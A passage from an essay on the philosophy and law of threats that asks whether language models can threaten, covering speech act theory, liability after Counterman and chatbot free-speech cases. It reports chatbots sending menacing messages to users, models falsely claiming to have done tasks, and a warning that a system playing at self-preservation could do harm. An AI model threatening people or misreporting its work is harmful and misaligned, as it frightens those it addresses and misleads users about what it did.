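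Schiller's theory fits less well when the hearer can do nothing to prevent the harm. A torturer who tells a prisoner what is coming, just to scare him, seems to Schiller to be making an announcement rather than a threat, since he doesn't want the prisoner to do or refrain from anything. "I will hurt you on Friday", from a stranger with no demands, might also be only an announcement. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions* can count such cases as threats. It treats an unconditional threat as an act that commits the speaker and a conditional one as a combination of illocutionary acts. This view is closer to the law, which does not require a true threat to include a demand.

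### Do threats need a frightened target?

Most speech act theorists class threatening as an illocutionary act. Searle and Daniel Vanderveken group it with promises and offers as a commissive, an act that commits the speaker to doing something. In 1989 Nicoloff argued instead that threats are a special type of perlocution. He held that an illocutionary act must have some conventional way of being made explicit, as a promise does in "I promise to come", whereas "I threaten to break your neck" sounds wrong.

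Blanco Salgueiro replies that people have an obvious motive for not saying that they are making a threat, since threats are disreputable and often illegal. They may well say so when they stop caring about appearances. In the film *Caché*, one character asks "Are you threatening me?" and the other confirms it. Kissine (2016), in *Non-Assertion Speech Acts*, also finds "I threaten you" unacceptable, but uses this against Searle, who thought that promises bind speakers because of what the words "I promise" conventionally mean. Threats commit speakers without any such formula.

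Blanco Salgueiro also suggests some tests for whether threatening is an act or an effect. "Are you threatening me or advising me?" is a natural question, which suggests that threatening and advising are acts of the same kind. "Are you asserting that or convincing me?" is odd, because convincing is an effect. "I'm not threatening you, I'm only warning you" can change how the hearer takes the words, whereas "I'm not frightening you" is useless if she is already afraid. He admits that the tests depend heavily on speakers' intuitions. The test about denials also needs a qualification. A denial changes what the speaker did only if the hearer has some reason to accept it, because a menacing speaker can deny making a threat just as easily as a friendly one.

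The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had another reason for calling threats perlocutionary. He linked illocutionary acts to the cooperative search for agreement, whereas someone who makes a threat is trying to get his own way. Blanco Salgueiro objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, and he seems right. Insults and accusations aren't cooperative either, and it would be strange to deny that they are illocutionary acts.

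Other accounts give the hearer's reaction a role. For Fraser, a speaker who threatens conveys two intentions: to do something the hearer will dislike, and to intimidate. His definition does not require the hearer to be intimidated, and he notes that nobody can guarantee success in threatening. *Threats as Illocutionary and Perlocutionary Acts*, which examines Joe Biden's threats to Vladimir Putin and Putin's response, concludes that threatening combines features of illocutionary and perlocutionary acts.

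The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a man sends two letters that say "I'll burn your house down". One gets lost and nobody opens it. The other reaches someone who understands it but isn't frightened.

If threatening is a perlocutionary act, like frightening, the man has only tried to threaten the firefighter. A mixed view that requires both an illocutionary act and a perlocutionary effect also has difficulty with this case, because the letter did not frighten the firefighter. On the illocutionary view, the man has threatened the firefighter, and the firefighter would surely tell the police the same.

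Supporters of the illocutionary view can still disagree about the lost letter. Austin thought that a promise normally requires an audience that hears the words and understands them as a promise. Without one, the speaker may only have attempted to promise. By the same rule, the lost letter is at most an attempted threat. Ogleznev reports that P. F. Strawson, another Oxford philosopher, required only that the speaker aim to be understood. On that view, the man might have made his threat as soon as he posted the letter. Fraser's wording fits Austin's view better, since an unopened letter conveys no intentions to anyone.

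American courts agree with the illocutionary view about the firefighter. They may be stricter than Austin about the lost letter, since Sotomayor noted that a threat need not reach its subject to be punishable. But Austin said only that "someone, perhaps the promisee" must hear a promise. His rule could therefore cover a case like *McRae*, in which fellow inmates heard the threats but the people they concerned did not.

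### A bluff is a threat, but a line in a play is not

Suppose a man says to his neighbor, "Touch my hedge again and I'll break your arm." If he intends to do it, the threat is sincere. If he doesn't, but wants the neighbor to believe he does, he is bluffing. If the two of them are rehearsing a play, his words are a non-serious utterance and he hasn't threatened anyone.

"He didn't mean it", "he wasn't serious" and "it was insincere" can describe both the bluff and the rehearsal. He doesn't mean to break the arm in either case, but he means the neighbor to take his words as a threat only when he's bluffing.

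On Searle's list, the bluff fails only the sincerity condition, while the rehearsal already fails condition 1, where Searle excluded acting in a play and telling jokes. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the neighbor knew everything the man was thinking. A bluff would stop working, but a rehearsal or a shared joke depends on both of them knowing what it is. By this test, a hoax caller who reports a bomb for a laugh is still bluffing, because he needs the staff to believe him.

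Austin drew a similar distinction between two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act at all, as when someone who is already married goes through a wedding. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act, but improperly. In Austin's example, a man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised, but in bad faith.

Austin had a moral reason for insisting on this. In a play by Euripides, Hippolytus says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If a promise were an inner act that the words only report, anyone could escape a promise by saying he had not meant it, and a bigamist could excuse his "I do" the same way. Austin preferred the saying that "our word is our bond". A man on trial for a threat he did not intend to carry out could offer Hippolytus's excuse too, but it would be no better justified.

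Ogleznev disagrees about promises, arguing that an insincere promise is not a promise at all. He says Searle cannot make the intention to act a necessary condition of promising and then accept promises without it. Searle's solution was to replace that condition, his condition 6, with a weaker one under which the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention, whether or not he has it. Ogleznev finds this unconvincing because the weaker condition no longer separates sincere promises from insincere ones.

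The objection has some force against the way Searle wrote his list, but it works badly for threats. It would imply that a robber who says "your money or your life" while holding an unloaded gun has not threatened anyone, and that his victim could discover this only after the robbery. Searle's weaker condition also helps explain bluffing, since a bluffer can be insincere only because he presents himself as having an intention.

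A speaker's powerlessness seems to cancel a threat only when it is obvious to both sides. If only the speaker knows about it, he can still bluff. Blanco Salgueiro suggests a broader rule, that a threat misfires if its target has nothing to fear from the speaker, much like a bet offered after the race has finished. Taken literally, this would mean that a harmless person could never bluff. Kissine's example of a promise suggests the narrower rule. A man who wrongly believes in Satan can promise to kill him, although he can't keep the promise. But if speaker and hearer each know that Satan doesn't exist, and know that the other knows it too, the hearer will look for a non-literal meaning.

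### Fiction as pretence

Austin wrote that a performative utterance, such as a promise or a bet, will be "in a peculiar way hollow or void" if an actor says it on stage, or if it appears in a poem or a soliloquy. He called such language "parasitic upon its normal use" and excluded it so that his theory would cover only ordinary circumstances, but he did not explain why it is different. The phrase "hollow or void" also blurs his own distinction. Elsewhere he uses "hollow" for promises that a speaker makes insincerely and "void" for acts that nobody has performed, and lines in a play belong only in the second group.

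In a 1975 essay on fictional discourse, Searle argued that a novelist who writes "the stranger drew a knife" only pretends to assert that a stranger drew a knife. The pretense isn't deceptive, because novelist and reader share conventions that suspend the usual rules, including the rule that commits a speaker to the truth of what she says. Searle thought that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that nothing in the wording has to mark it as fiction.

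When a novelist writes that a stranger threatened a witness, the novelist is pretending to report a threat. Within the story, the stranger's threat may be sincere or a bluff, but the novelist hasn't threatened anyone. In a play, the actor pretends to be the stranger and to make the threat himself.

The main objection is that pretending to assert something isn't enough to make it fiction. Somebody who mimics a colleague also pretends to make assertions, but he isn't telling a story. The philosopher Gregory Currie argued that novelists do perform a real illocutionary act by inviting readers to imagine what the text describes.

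Searle's essay already contained a reply. He held that the meaning of a sentence determines which illocutionary act a speaker performs with it. If novelists used ordinary sentences to perform a special act of storytelling, those sentences would need new meanings, and readers would have to relearn the language to follow a novel. The reply is weak because its premise is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in discussing another of his papers, that what a speaker is doing depends on context as well as meaning. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has the same meaning whether it is a prediction or a threat.

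Currie therefore seems to have the stronger argument about novels, but under both theories, a novelist who pretends to report a threat or invites readers to imagine one has not made a threat.

Searle also allowed for serious statements inside a work of fiction. His example was the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, which he took to be Tolstoy's own assertion. A threat could also be made through fiction. The man with the hedge could threaten his neighbor by writing a short story, with the right names and address, in which someone breaks the neighbor's arm, and pushing it through the neighbor's letterbox.

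### Jokes and bluffs in the law

American law divides these cases much as speech act theory does, counting bluffs as threats and excluding jokes. They differ when speaker and listener disagree about whether the words were a joke. Austin said that a speaker must utter the words of a promise "seriously" and "so as to be taken" seriously. He treated these requirements as one, which usually makes no difference. It does make a difference for the hypothetical letter from *Elonis*, whose author expects the recipient to laugh but whose recipient takes it seriously.

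The Supreme Court called that letter a threat. Fraser's definition suggests it was not one, if the definition requires the author to actually intend to intimidate and not just appear to. Schiller notes that a "joke" threat can still get a speaker into legal trouble if it seems credible enough, though philosophers might hesitate to call it a threat.

Speech act theory therefore gives some support to Sotomayor's view that threatening is "an intentional act", but it does not rule out Kagan's accidental threats. Schiller doubts that a threatening intention is enough to make something a threat, and he leaves open whether people can threaten unintentionally, as they can do some other things.

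## Can a language model threaten anyone?

On Fraser's definition, a speaker who threatens conveys two intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. A lack of intentions wouldn't by itself rule out threats by a model, because a speaker can convey an intention he doesn't have, as a bluffer does. Most of the debate is about assertion, the act of stating that something is so, and its arguments don't all apply to threats.

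### Arguments that a model cannot speak

The bluntest argument that a model cannot threaten anyone is that speaking is a way of acting, and to act is to pursue a goal of one's own. On this view, a model has only the goals that designers and users give it, so it never acts and therefore never threatens. Some philosophers add a test, which is whether an error could have been deliberate. A clerk who hands a customer the wrong form may have made a mistake or may have wanted to get rid of her, but a ticket machine that prints the wrong ticket can only have a fault. Google also treated Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy as a fault.

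The claim that software can only malfunction is the weak point. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this test. If one learned to send menacing emails because the recipients then paid their bills, the menace would have a purpose, even though someone else had set the goal of collecting the money. Employees also pursue goals set by others. But Butlin holds that a system whose designers fix its goals lacks desires in the fuller human sense, so on his view a model could be an agent without having anything like malice.

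Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't have intentions about what other people think, which threats seem to require. For example, a loan shark who announces a visit intends the debtor to recognize what he has in mind and to be afraid for that reason. Tiehen takes no position on whether models have intentions of other kinds.

1. A system that learns only from statistics cannot learn what causes what. Tiehen takes this thesis from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Records from Murcia, in Spain, show that rain was more likely after the local church had prayed for it. Economists think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone fits equally well with prayers that worked.
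2. To understand minds is to understand causes, such as that fear makes people run away.
3. A model therefore has no grasp of fear, belief or intention. It has only learned how the words for them occur together.
4. Performing a speech act requires intending the hearer to recognize an intention. A model can't do this, so it can't assert, promise or threaten.

Tiehen imagines a chatbot that answers a church's prayer requests. It could write "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments and still not be praying. By the same reasoning, it could produce the loan shark's sentence without threatening the debtor.

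One objection is that models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want..."), compared with 82% for people. He replies that a model could get these answers from statistical relations among words like "believe" and "want". That is possible, but the experiments he discusses mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

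The first step is more doubtful. Pearl's thesis concerns systems that passively observe. But developers also train models by rewarding or penalizing what the models write, which is closer to trying something and seeing what happens, and the training text contains many reports of other people's experiments. Tiehen acknowledges that the thesis is controversial and largely assumes it to see what follows.

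He also concedes that the fourth step fails on some theories of speech acts. Expressionists think that a speech act expresses the speaker's state of mind and need not aim to affect the hearer's. This view is attractive for threats because a growling dog can show a mailman that it is ready to bite without having any beliefs about what he thinks. But the dog really is ready to bite, so an expressionist would still have to find something like an intention in the model.

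Tiehen grants that a model's sentences have their conventional meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, because they think literal meaning depends on intentions that models can't plausibly have. If they are right, Gemini's "Please die" had no literal meaning, although any English speaker would still read it the same way.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from respect that present-day models can't assert anything. In an ideal conversation, he says, each speaker gives proper weight to what the other is trying to find out. He calls this discursive respect and holds that people who receive it in a shared enterprise ought to return it. Nobody owes a chatbot this respect, so he argues that a chatbot can't be showing it and isn't a cooperative speaker. He thinks that asserting requires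 the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.

A critic could argue in the opposite direction, starting from the fact that chatbots fit their answers to what users are trying to find out. If that amounts to respect, then either people owe chatbots something in return or respect doesn't always have to be mutual. Almotahari answers that anything that functions as respect would give its possessor a moral standing that current models lack, but the critic is questioning whether respect and moral standing are connected in this way.

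Even if the argument works for assertion, it does little to rule out threats. A robber can threaten his victim without showing him any respect. Almotahari follows a tradition which holds that uncooperative speech is possible only where speakers regularly cooperate. But other people can provide that cooperation without the robber, and a chatbot's readers belong to a community of cooperative speakers whether or not the chatbot does.

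### Something short of speech

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Training for accuracy may give a model's outputs that function, but they think models fail the second requirement.

Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and that training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to users' verdicts. But losing credibility is a real sanction only if it is also bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to criticism but has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. They see little reason to think that current chatbots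 are conscious or care about anything, so they put chatbots in the same category as the thermometer.

A threat doesn't have to describe anything, so the first requirement doesn't apply. The second has a rough counterpart in the loan shark's reputation, which suffers if he doesn't carry out his threats. A chatbot that produces a threatening message and doesn't follow through loses nothing it cares about, although the company that runs it may lose customers. An anonymous letter writer may also escape every consequence, but he is at least capable of suffering them.

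Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. They compare chatbots to a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She is doing something like telling, though she only partly understands the words and other people's minds. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots can do it too, though with a different mix of abilities. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers found patterns of activity inside Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The models therefore seem to have something a little like beliefs.

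Mitchell Green and Jan Michel are open to the idea that machines can perform speech acts, but they doubt that speech acts come in degrees. They would say that a person has either made a bet or not. Threats by children make it easier to accept that speech acts do come in degrees. A four-year-old who yells "I'll kill you" at his brother has a poor understanding of death, but he does want his brother to back off, so "sort of a threat" seems a fair description.

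This is hard to extend to chatbots because the best evidence that they resemble speakers concerns how they track truth, which matters least to threats. As evidence of intentions, Williams and Bayne can point only to internal states that trigger tasks such as translating a word or naming a capital city. Those states guide what a model writes next, which is much less than a plan to hurt someone days later.

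### Empty threats

A threat requires an expressed intention and some real or apparent control over the harm, but not belief in a stated fact. Control is much easier to check than belief. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked for control in the case of promises. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" often has no scheduler and won't run again until the user sends another message. Tang and colleagues call such a promise empty, and anyone who knows the chatbot's setup can identify it as soon as it appears.

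Tang and colleagues sent 293 follow-up requests to several models. In one condition, four small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had no tools and received no information about their setup. They made an empty promise or falsely reported having done the task in 45.9% of their responses in that condition. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%.

The study sorts empty promises into three kinds, and "I will hurt you on Friday" could be any of them. The model may have no tool that can hurt anyone, it may not be running on Friday, or, if the threat depends on an accomplice, it may have no way to recruit one. The Bing chatbot's promise to report Marvin von Hagen to the authorities seems to be the first kind, because the chatbot could not act outside the chat box.

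These threats are not quite bluffs, because a model may not know what it can do after the conversation ends, whereas a man who bluffs about breaking his neighbor's arm knows he won't do it. When Tang and colleagues supplied that information, the small models' failures fell by nearly half in the setups where they couldn't do what the user asked. The models had therefore made some of the earlier promises because they didn't know their setup, which is closer to making a mistake than to pretending.

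An empty promise to send a reminder fails the person who relies on it, because no reminder arrives. An empty threat can still succeed, because a bill payer who believes a menacing email pays up and never finds out that nothing would have happened. Apologies are more like promises in this respect. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, which can't do the important things that apologies normally do. A threat can do harm without somebody behind it, which an apology needs to be worth having.

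The recipient usually can't inspect the sender's setup and may not know whether the sender is a person. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens presents this as a dilemma about emails that make promises, give orders or offer jobs. Most theories of speech acts require the speaker to have an intention. The main alternative requires uptake from the audience, but its supporters usually explain uptake as recognizing the speaker's intention, so it usually requires an intention too. Readers must then either stop treating an email as a promise unless they know that a human wrote it, or accept that software can promise.

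Withholding judgment about a threat until its source is known is dangerous. A woman who gets an email saying that someone will hurt her on Friday would be foolish to wait until she knows who or what wrote it.

Cousens proposes that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The score is a running record of where a conversation stands, including what the parties have settled and what they may now do. An emailed order could then count as an order even if no one intended it. This fits the Supreme Court's view of the anonymous letter in *Elonis*. But the proposal also implies that people could threaten by accident, which Sotomayor denied and Kagan accepted. Cousens accepts that speech acts in general can be accidental. Promises and orders, however, create obligations that a score can record, whereas a threat gives the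 target no claim on anyone. Cousens would have to explain what a threat adds to the score besides a reason to be afraid.

### Is it all make-believe?

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless and asks why people who respond to it aren't simply confused. He answers that they are playing a game of make-believe. A banana can be a dagger in a children's game, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Text on a screen can likewise be a prop that leads users to imagine a character who asks questions and gives answers.

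Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a therapist called DOCTOR by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded. Mallory thinks she was more likely absorbed in a fiction, much like theatergoers who cry over a character's death. If she had believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

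Murray Shanahan and two co-authors reached a related view in a 2023 *Nature* article on role play with language models. They describe a chatbot as playing a part suggested by its training text and the conversation so far, but not as committed to any single part. They compare it to someone playing twenty questions who has no object in mind and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. A menacing reply would then belong to a character the model happened to be playing, and another run of the same conversation might produce a friendly reply.

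Neither account shows that everything a chatbot writes is a non-serious utterance, like a line in a play. A line in a play is harmless because actor and audience both understand that the words belong to a story, and neither account guarantees that a chatbot's reader shares that understanding. Mallory admits that someone arguing with a bot on Twitter isn't playing any game and may believe that he is arguing with a person. On his theory, whether a thing is a prop depends on how people use it, so a chatbot's email is not a prop for a stranger who takes it at face value. Reddy knew that he was using a chatbot, but he was doing homework, and nothing in the task invited him to imagine a character who wanted him dead.

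Readers can also learn real facts from a make-believe speaker, which Mallory wants his theory to explain. Siri only fictionally says that the film starts at eight, yet people who turn up then see it. A fictional threat could be informative in the same way. If a chatbot connected to someone's files writes that it will delete them, the words may be good evidence of what the software is about to do, whether or not there is a character who means it. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a system that merely plays at self-preservation could do as much harm as a person fighting for survival, if it has the means to act.

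Williams and Bayne object that Mallory puts advanced chatbots on the same level as pocket calculators, when chatbots are much closer to being speakers. The theory also has to distinguish a chatbot telling a user a story about a murderer from a chatbot telling him that it will murder him. If all chatbot talk is make-believe, the murderer story would be a story within the make-believe, while the statement to the user would be a threat within it. People would still have to distinguish serious from non-serious words, using much the same evidence as before.

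### Speaking through a model

Perhaps a person who speaks through the model makes the threat, rather than the model itself. Williams and Bayne trace this proxy view to Nickel, who describes a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is making the request, even though his daughter says the words. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to fine motorists. They treat the fines as the department's because the department backs whatever the system issues.

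The view works well for a draft. Suppose a user asks for a message to his former partner, and the model writes "I will hurt you on Friday". If the user sends it, the threat is his, as it would be if he had copied the line from a novel. Until then, he has prepared a threat but hasn't made one to her. Tang and colleagues apply the same principle when they exclude drafted emails from their count, because such text doesn't express a commitment of the model's own.

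Suppose instead that he lets a program answer all his mail and never reads the replies. He then resembles the police department, which endorses its system's outputs in advance. But a shop owner who lets an assistant answer the phone does not threaten a customer just because the assistant does. General permission to speak for someone doesn't obviously extend to a death threat that person would have forbidden.

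Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem even for the easier cases. A proxy who reads from a script only relays someone else's words, but one who chooses the words makes his own assertions about what his principal thinks, so he needs the abilities that are in dispute. For threats, the problem is most serious when the user gives an agent a goal, such as collecting a debt, and the agent comes up with the threatening message itself.

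Gemini's message to Reddy has no plausible principal, meaning someone on whose behalf it was sent. Reddy can hardly have threatened himself, and the message broke Google's policies. Nickel allows that sometimes nobody may be responsible for machine speech. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that proxies can't take on this responsibility and suggests that the chatbot itself is the best candidate. That leaves a choice between denying that machines speak and broadening the idea of responsibility.

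Löhr's argument makes the choice seem starker than it is for a hostile message. A promise needs somebody who is obliged to keep it, so without a speaker the recipient has nobody to hold to it. A person harmed by a threat mainly needs somebody to be held responsible for the harm. That is possible even if nobody made the threat, just as a manufacturer can be to blame for a faulty product without having said anything to the customer.

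### Fear without a threat

Suppose an AI agent sends a woman an email that reads as a threat about Friday, and she has never heard of the agent or its user. She stays home from work, losing a day's pay, calls the police and asks a friend to sleep on her couch. Tiehen's account implies that nobody has threatened her, while Cousens's leaves open that somebody or something has. Her losses are the same whichever account is right, because the fear and disruption that concerned the Court in *Virginia v. Black* can both occur without an illocutionary act.

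Like a storm, the email can frighten her without performing a speech act, but it frightens her because she takes the words to express somebody's intention to hurt her. She may be wrong about that, as she would be about a bluff. Learning that a machine wrote the email might calm her down, especially if she also learned that the machine could do nothing but write. But Reddy was frightened even though he knew all along that he was reading a chatbot's output.

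## Whose state of mind counts in law when a machine wrote the words?

A prosecutor could probably show that a reasonable person would read the email about Friday as a threat, but would have a harder time finding a defendant. Since *Counterman*, the state has to prove that the speaker was at least reckless about whether his words would be taken as a threat. If an AI agent chose the words and sent them before anyone had read them, it isn't clear that any person meets that standard.

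In a footnote in *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished knowing what a message contains from knowing that others would find it threatening, and noted that everyone agreed the state must prove the first. For example, a man who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing there is a threatening letter inside is not liable for the letter. Neither is a foreigner who conveys a threat in English without understanding the language, an example the Court considered "fairly preposterous". Chatbots have made that kind of case more plausible. A landlord who can't read Polish and asks a chatbot to translate his complaint into it won't know whether "you'll regret this" has turned into something worse.

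### The sender, the operator and the developer

A user who reads a draft before sending it is the easiest person to judge. He knows the contents, so a court would ask only whether he saw the risk that his former partner would feel threatened.

If he sends it unread, a lot depends on what he asked for. A man who wanted a polite reminder about a debt is in much the same position as the courier with the envelope, but one who asked for "something that'll scare him into paying" has a good idea of what the message says. Criminal courts also often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though he knew it, so choosing not to read the message might not protect him.

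An operator, meaning a business that uses a model for its own purposes, rarely sees individual messages. Suppose a debt-collection firm runs an agent that emails thousands of people a week. If nothing has ever gone wrong, the firm can plausibly compare itself to the courier. If dozens of debtors have complained about threats of violence and the firm has knowingly left the agent running despite the serious risk, that sounds like recklessness. But the footnote seems to require knowledge of what the particular message said, and nobody at the firm has read it. The justices were not considering a courier who knows that one in every few hundred envelopes contains a threat, and it isn't clear how their rule would apply to him.

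The developer is even further removed from the specific words. Its engineers know that a model holding millions of conversations will occasionally produce something menacing, but not when or to whom. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison point out in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that developers influence the general types of output but don't control specific outputs. They set aside the uncommon case of a malevolent developer who trains a model to do harm. That case would be easy under the law of threats too, because training a model to frighten people is good evidence of purpose. An ordinary developer that tests its models and trains them not to threaten anyone could argue that the remaining risk is justifiable.

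It may turn out that nobody is guilty. The philosophical idea of speaking through a proxy also doesn't apply when no one has approved the message. Kagan was willing to let some real threats go unpunished to reassure honest speakers. But fear of prison doesn't silence a language model, so it is fair to ask whom the reassurance is for here.

### Judging software by objective standards

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a similar idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). If liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability for harm by using a program to cause it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI programs by objective standards, and make the people and companies who design, deploy and use the programs responsible for meeting those standards. A court might presume that an actor intends the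 foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care to reduce the risk.

In the debt-collection case, the woman's lawyer would no longer have to find someone who had read the email. He could ask whether the firm had tested the agent, whether it checked outgoing messages for violent wording, and what it did about earlier complaints. The firm will usually have records of all this.

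An objective rule would burden people even if software has no liberty to lose. A developer that feared being sued over careless wording would probably train its models to refuse to write murder scenes and to tone down threats when summarizing emails, which would leave its users worse off. A standard of reasonable care reduces the problem because a company would not be liable for every bad sentence, but cautious companies tend to restrict more than the law requires.

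Ayres and Balkin's standard also faces a constitutional obstacle. The majority in *Counterman* rejected negligence as a basis for punishing threats, and Barrett complained in her dissent (reproduced on FindLaw) that the ruling restricts civil liability as much as criminal liability. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as it protects a person's words, a court might have to reject their standard for threats, however sensible it is.

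### Is the output speech at all?

The first American court to face that question left it open. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character's last messages to him were affectionate rather than threatening, but the companies argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's output, a defence that could apply to anything it writes.

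In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared the app to video games, which the First Amendment protects, and she faulted them for not explaining how the two were alike.

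Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this baffling, because words strung together are obviously speech. He thinks Conway could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The companies had avoided that question by arguing only that users have a right to the content, which Goldman compares to using the passive voice because it leaves out who created it. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the Washington think tank AEI, criticizes Conway more narrowly for drawing on a solo opinion by Justice Barrett about platforms that use AI to moderate other people's posts, which is different from producing new text.

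Conway didn't need to identify a speaker for some of Garcia's claims, because she treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as its lack of age checks. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without knowing about the defect. A companion app whose characters threaten their users might also be defective. Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it expresses. That objection would be especially strong against a claim about threats, because the defect would consist of words.

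A separate claim, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, did require actual knowledge. Conway found that knowledge in the allegation that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of an earlier model and raised concerns. A company can therefore have a legally relevant state of mind about a model's general risks without knowing what a particular message said.

No court will now answer Conway's question in that case unless it is reopened. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several such suits.

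Atkinson and colleagues would turn Conway's doubt into a rule. The First Amendment protects a black armband a student wears to protest a war, but not black scraps on a garment factory floor, because only the student meant the cloth to convey something. They argue that models lack the sentience and self-awareness needed for such an intention, and that developers don't intend any particular message. On this view, virtually nothing a general-purpose model writes is protected speech, and users have little or no constitutional right to receive it. If they are correct, a state would not need the true-threats exception to restrict menacing output, because the output would not be protected in the first place.

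Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals, drug prices and computer code, and he says they have never required a human author. Developers shape a chatbot's output by choosing its training material and guardrails, but he thinks the search for a human speaker is a distraction because listeners have their own rights. The Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and Lyons thinks a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights is exercising the same freedom.

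Lyons's precedents help him less than they seem to, because people wrote the propaganda and the recipes, even if the courts did not dwell on who they were. Atkinson and colleagues argue that no binding American decision protects anything made without significant and intentional human involvement. They cite an appeals court that declined to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat. But if no one has a right to a chatbot's output, as their position implies, it is hard to see what in the First Amendment would stop a government from forbidding chatbots to criticize it. Lyons dismisses the lack of a human author too easily, but his concern about government control of what people may read matters more.

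For threats, listeners' rights matter most where a user asked for the words, such as a villain's line in a crime story or a summary of a frightening email. A right to receive information is a poor answer to the woman who complains about the message about Friday, because she did not want it. A company could instead claim the output as its own speech, but it would then be the speaker, and a court could ask what it knew. Atkinson and colleagues observe that no large AI company has made that claim, and they quote a Google help page which says that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views.

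### A reasonable reader of ChatGPT

In a defamation case, a Georgia court applied an objective test to a chatbot's words. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a journalist was using ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint for an article. The summary falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. Two of them are relevant to threats.

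One concerned the words, which under Georgia law must be a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output that way. AEI attributes the finding to the warnings and red flags that the journalist had seen. Cason could decide this without asking what ChatGPT meant, which suggests that courts can apply the objective half of the threats test that way too.

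The other ground concerned fault, so Cason examined OpenAI's conduct. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her refusal to call a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She reasoned that under such a rule, no company could operate a model like ChatGPT without being liable for its errors, however careful it was. By the same logic, a developer isn't reckless about threats just because it knows that its model will occasionally produce one. But Cason is a trial judge, so other judges are free to disagree, and her reasoning would be less helpful to an operator that had ignored many complaints about the same agent.

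Walters argued that OpenAI was using warnings to gain immunity. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he called the company "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and then repeats it.

A warning of that kind would protect a company less if it were accused of sending threats. OpenAI warns users in its terms that output "may not always be accurate", which is a reason to doubt a claim about embezzlement. But readers fear a threat because they think someone will act on it, not because they think it is accurate reporting. A more useful notice would state that a machine wrote the message and can do nothing outside the chat window.

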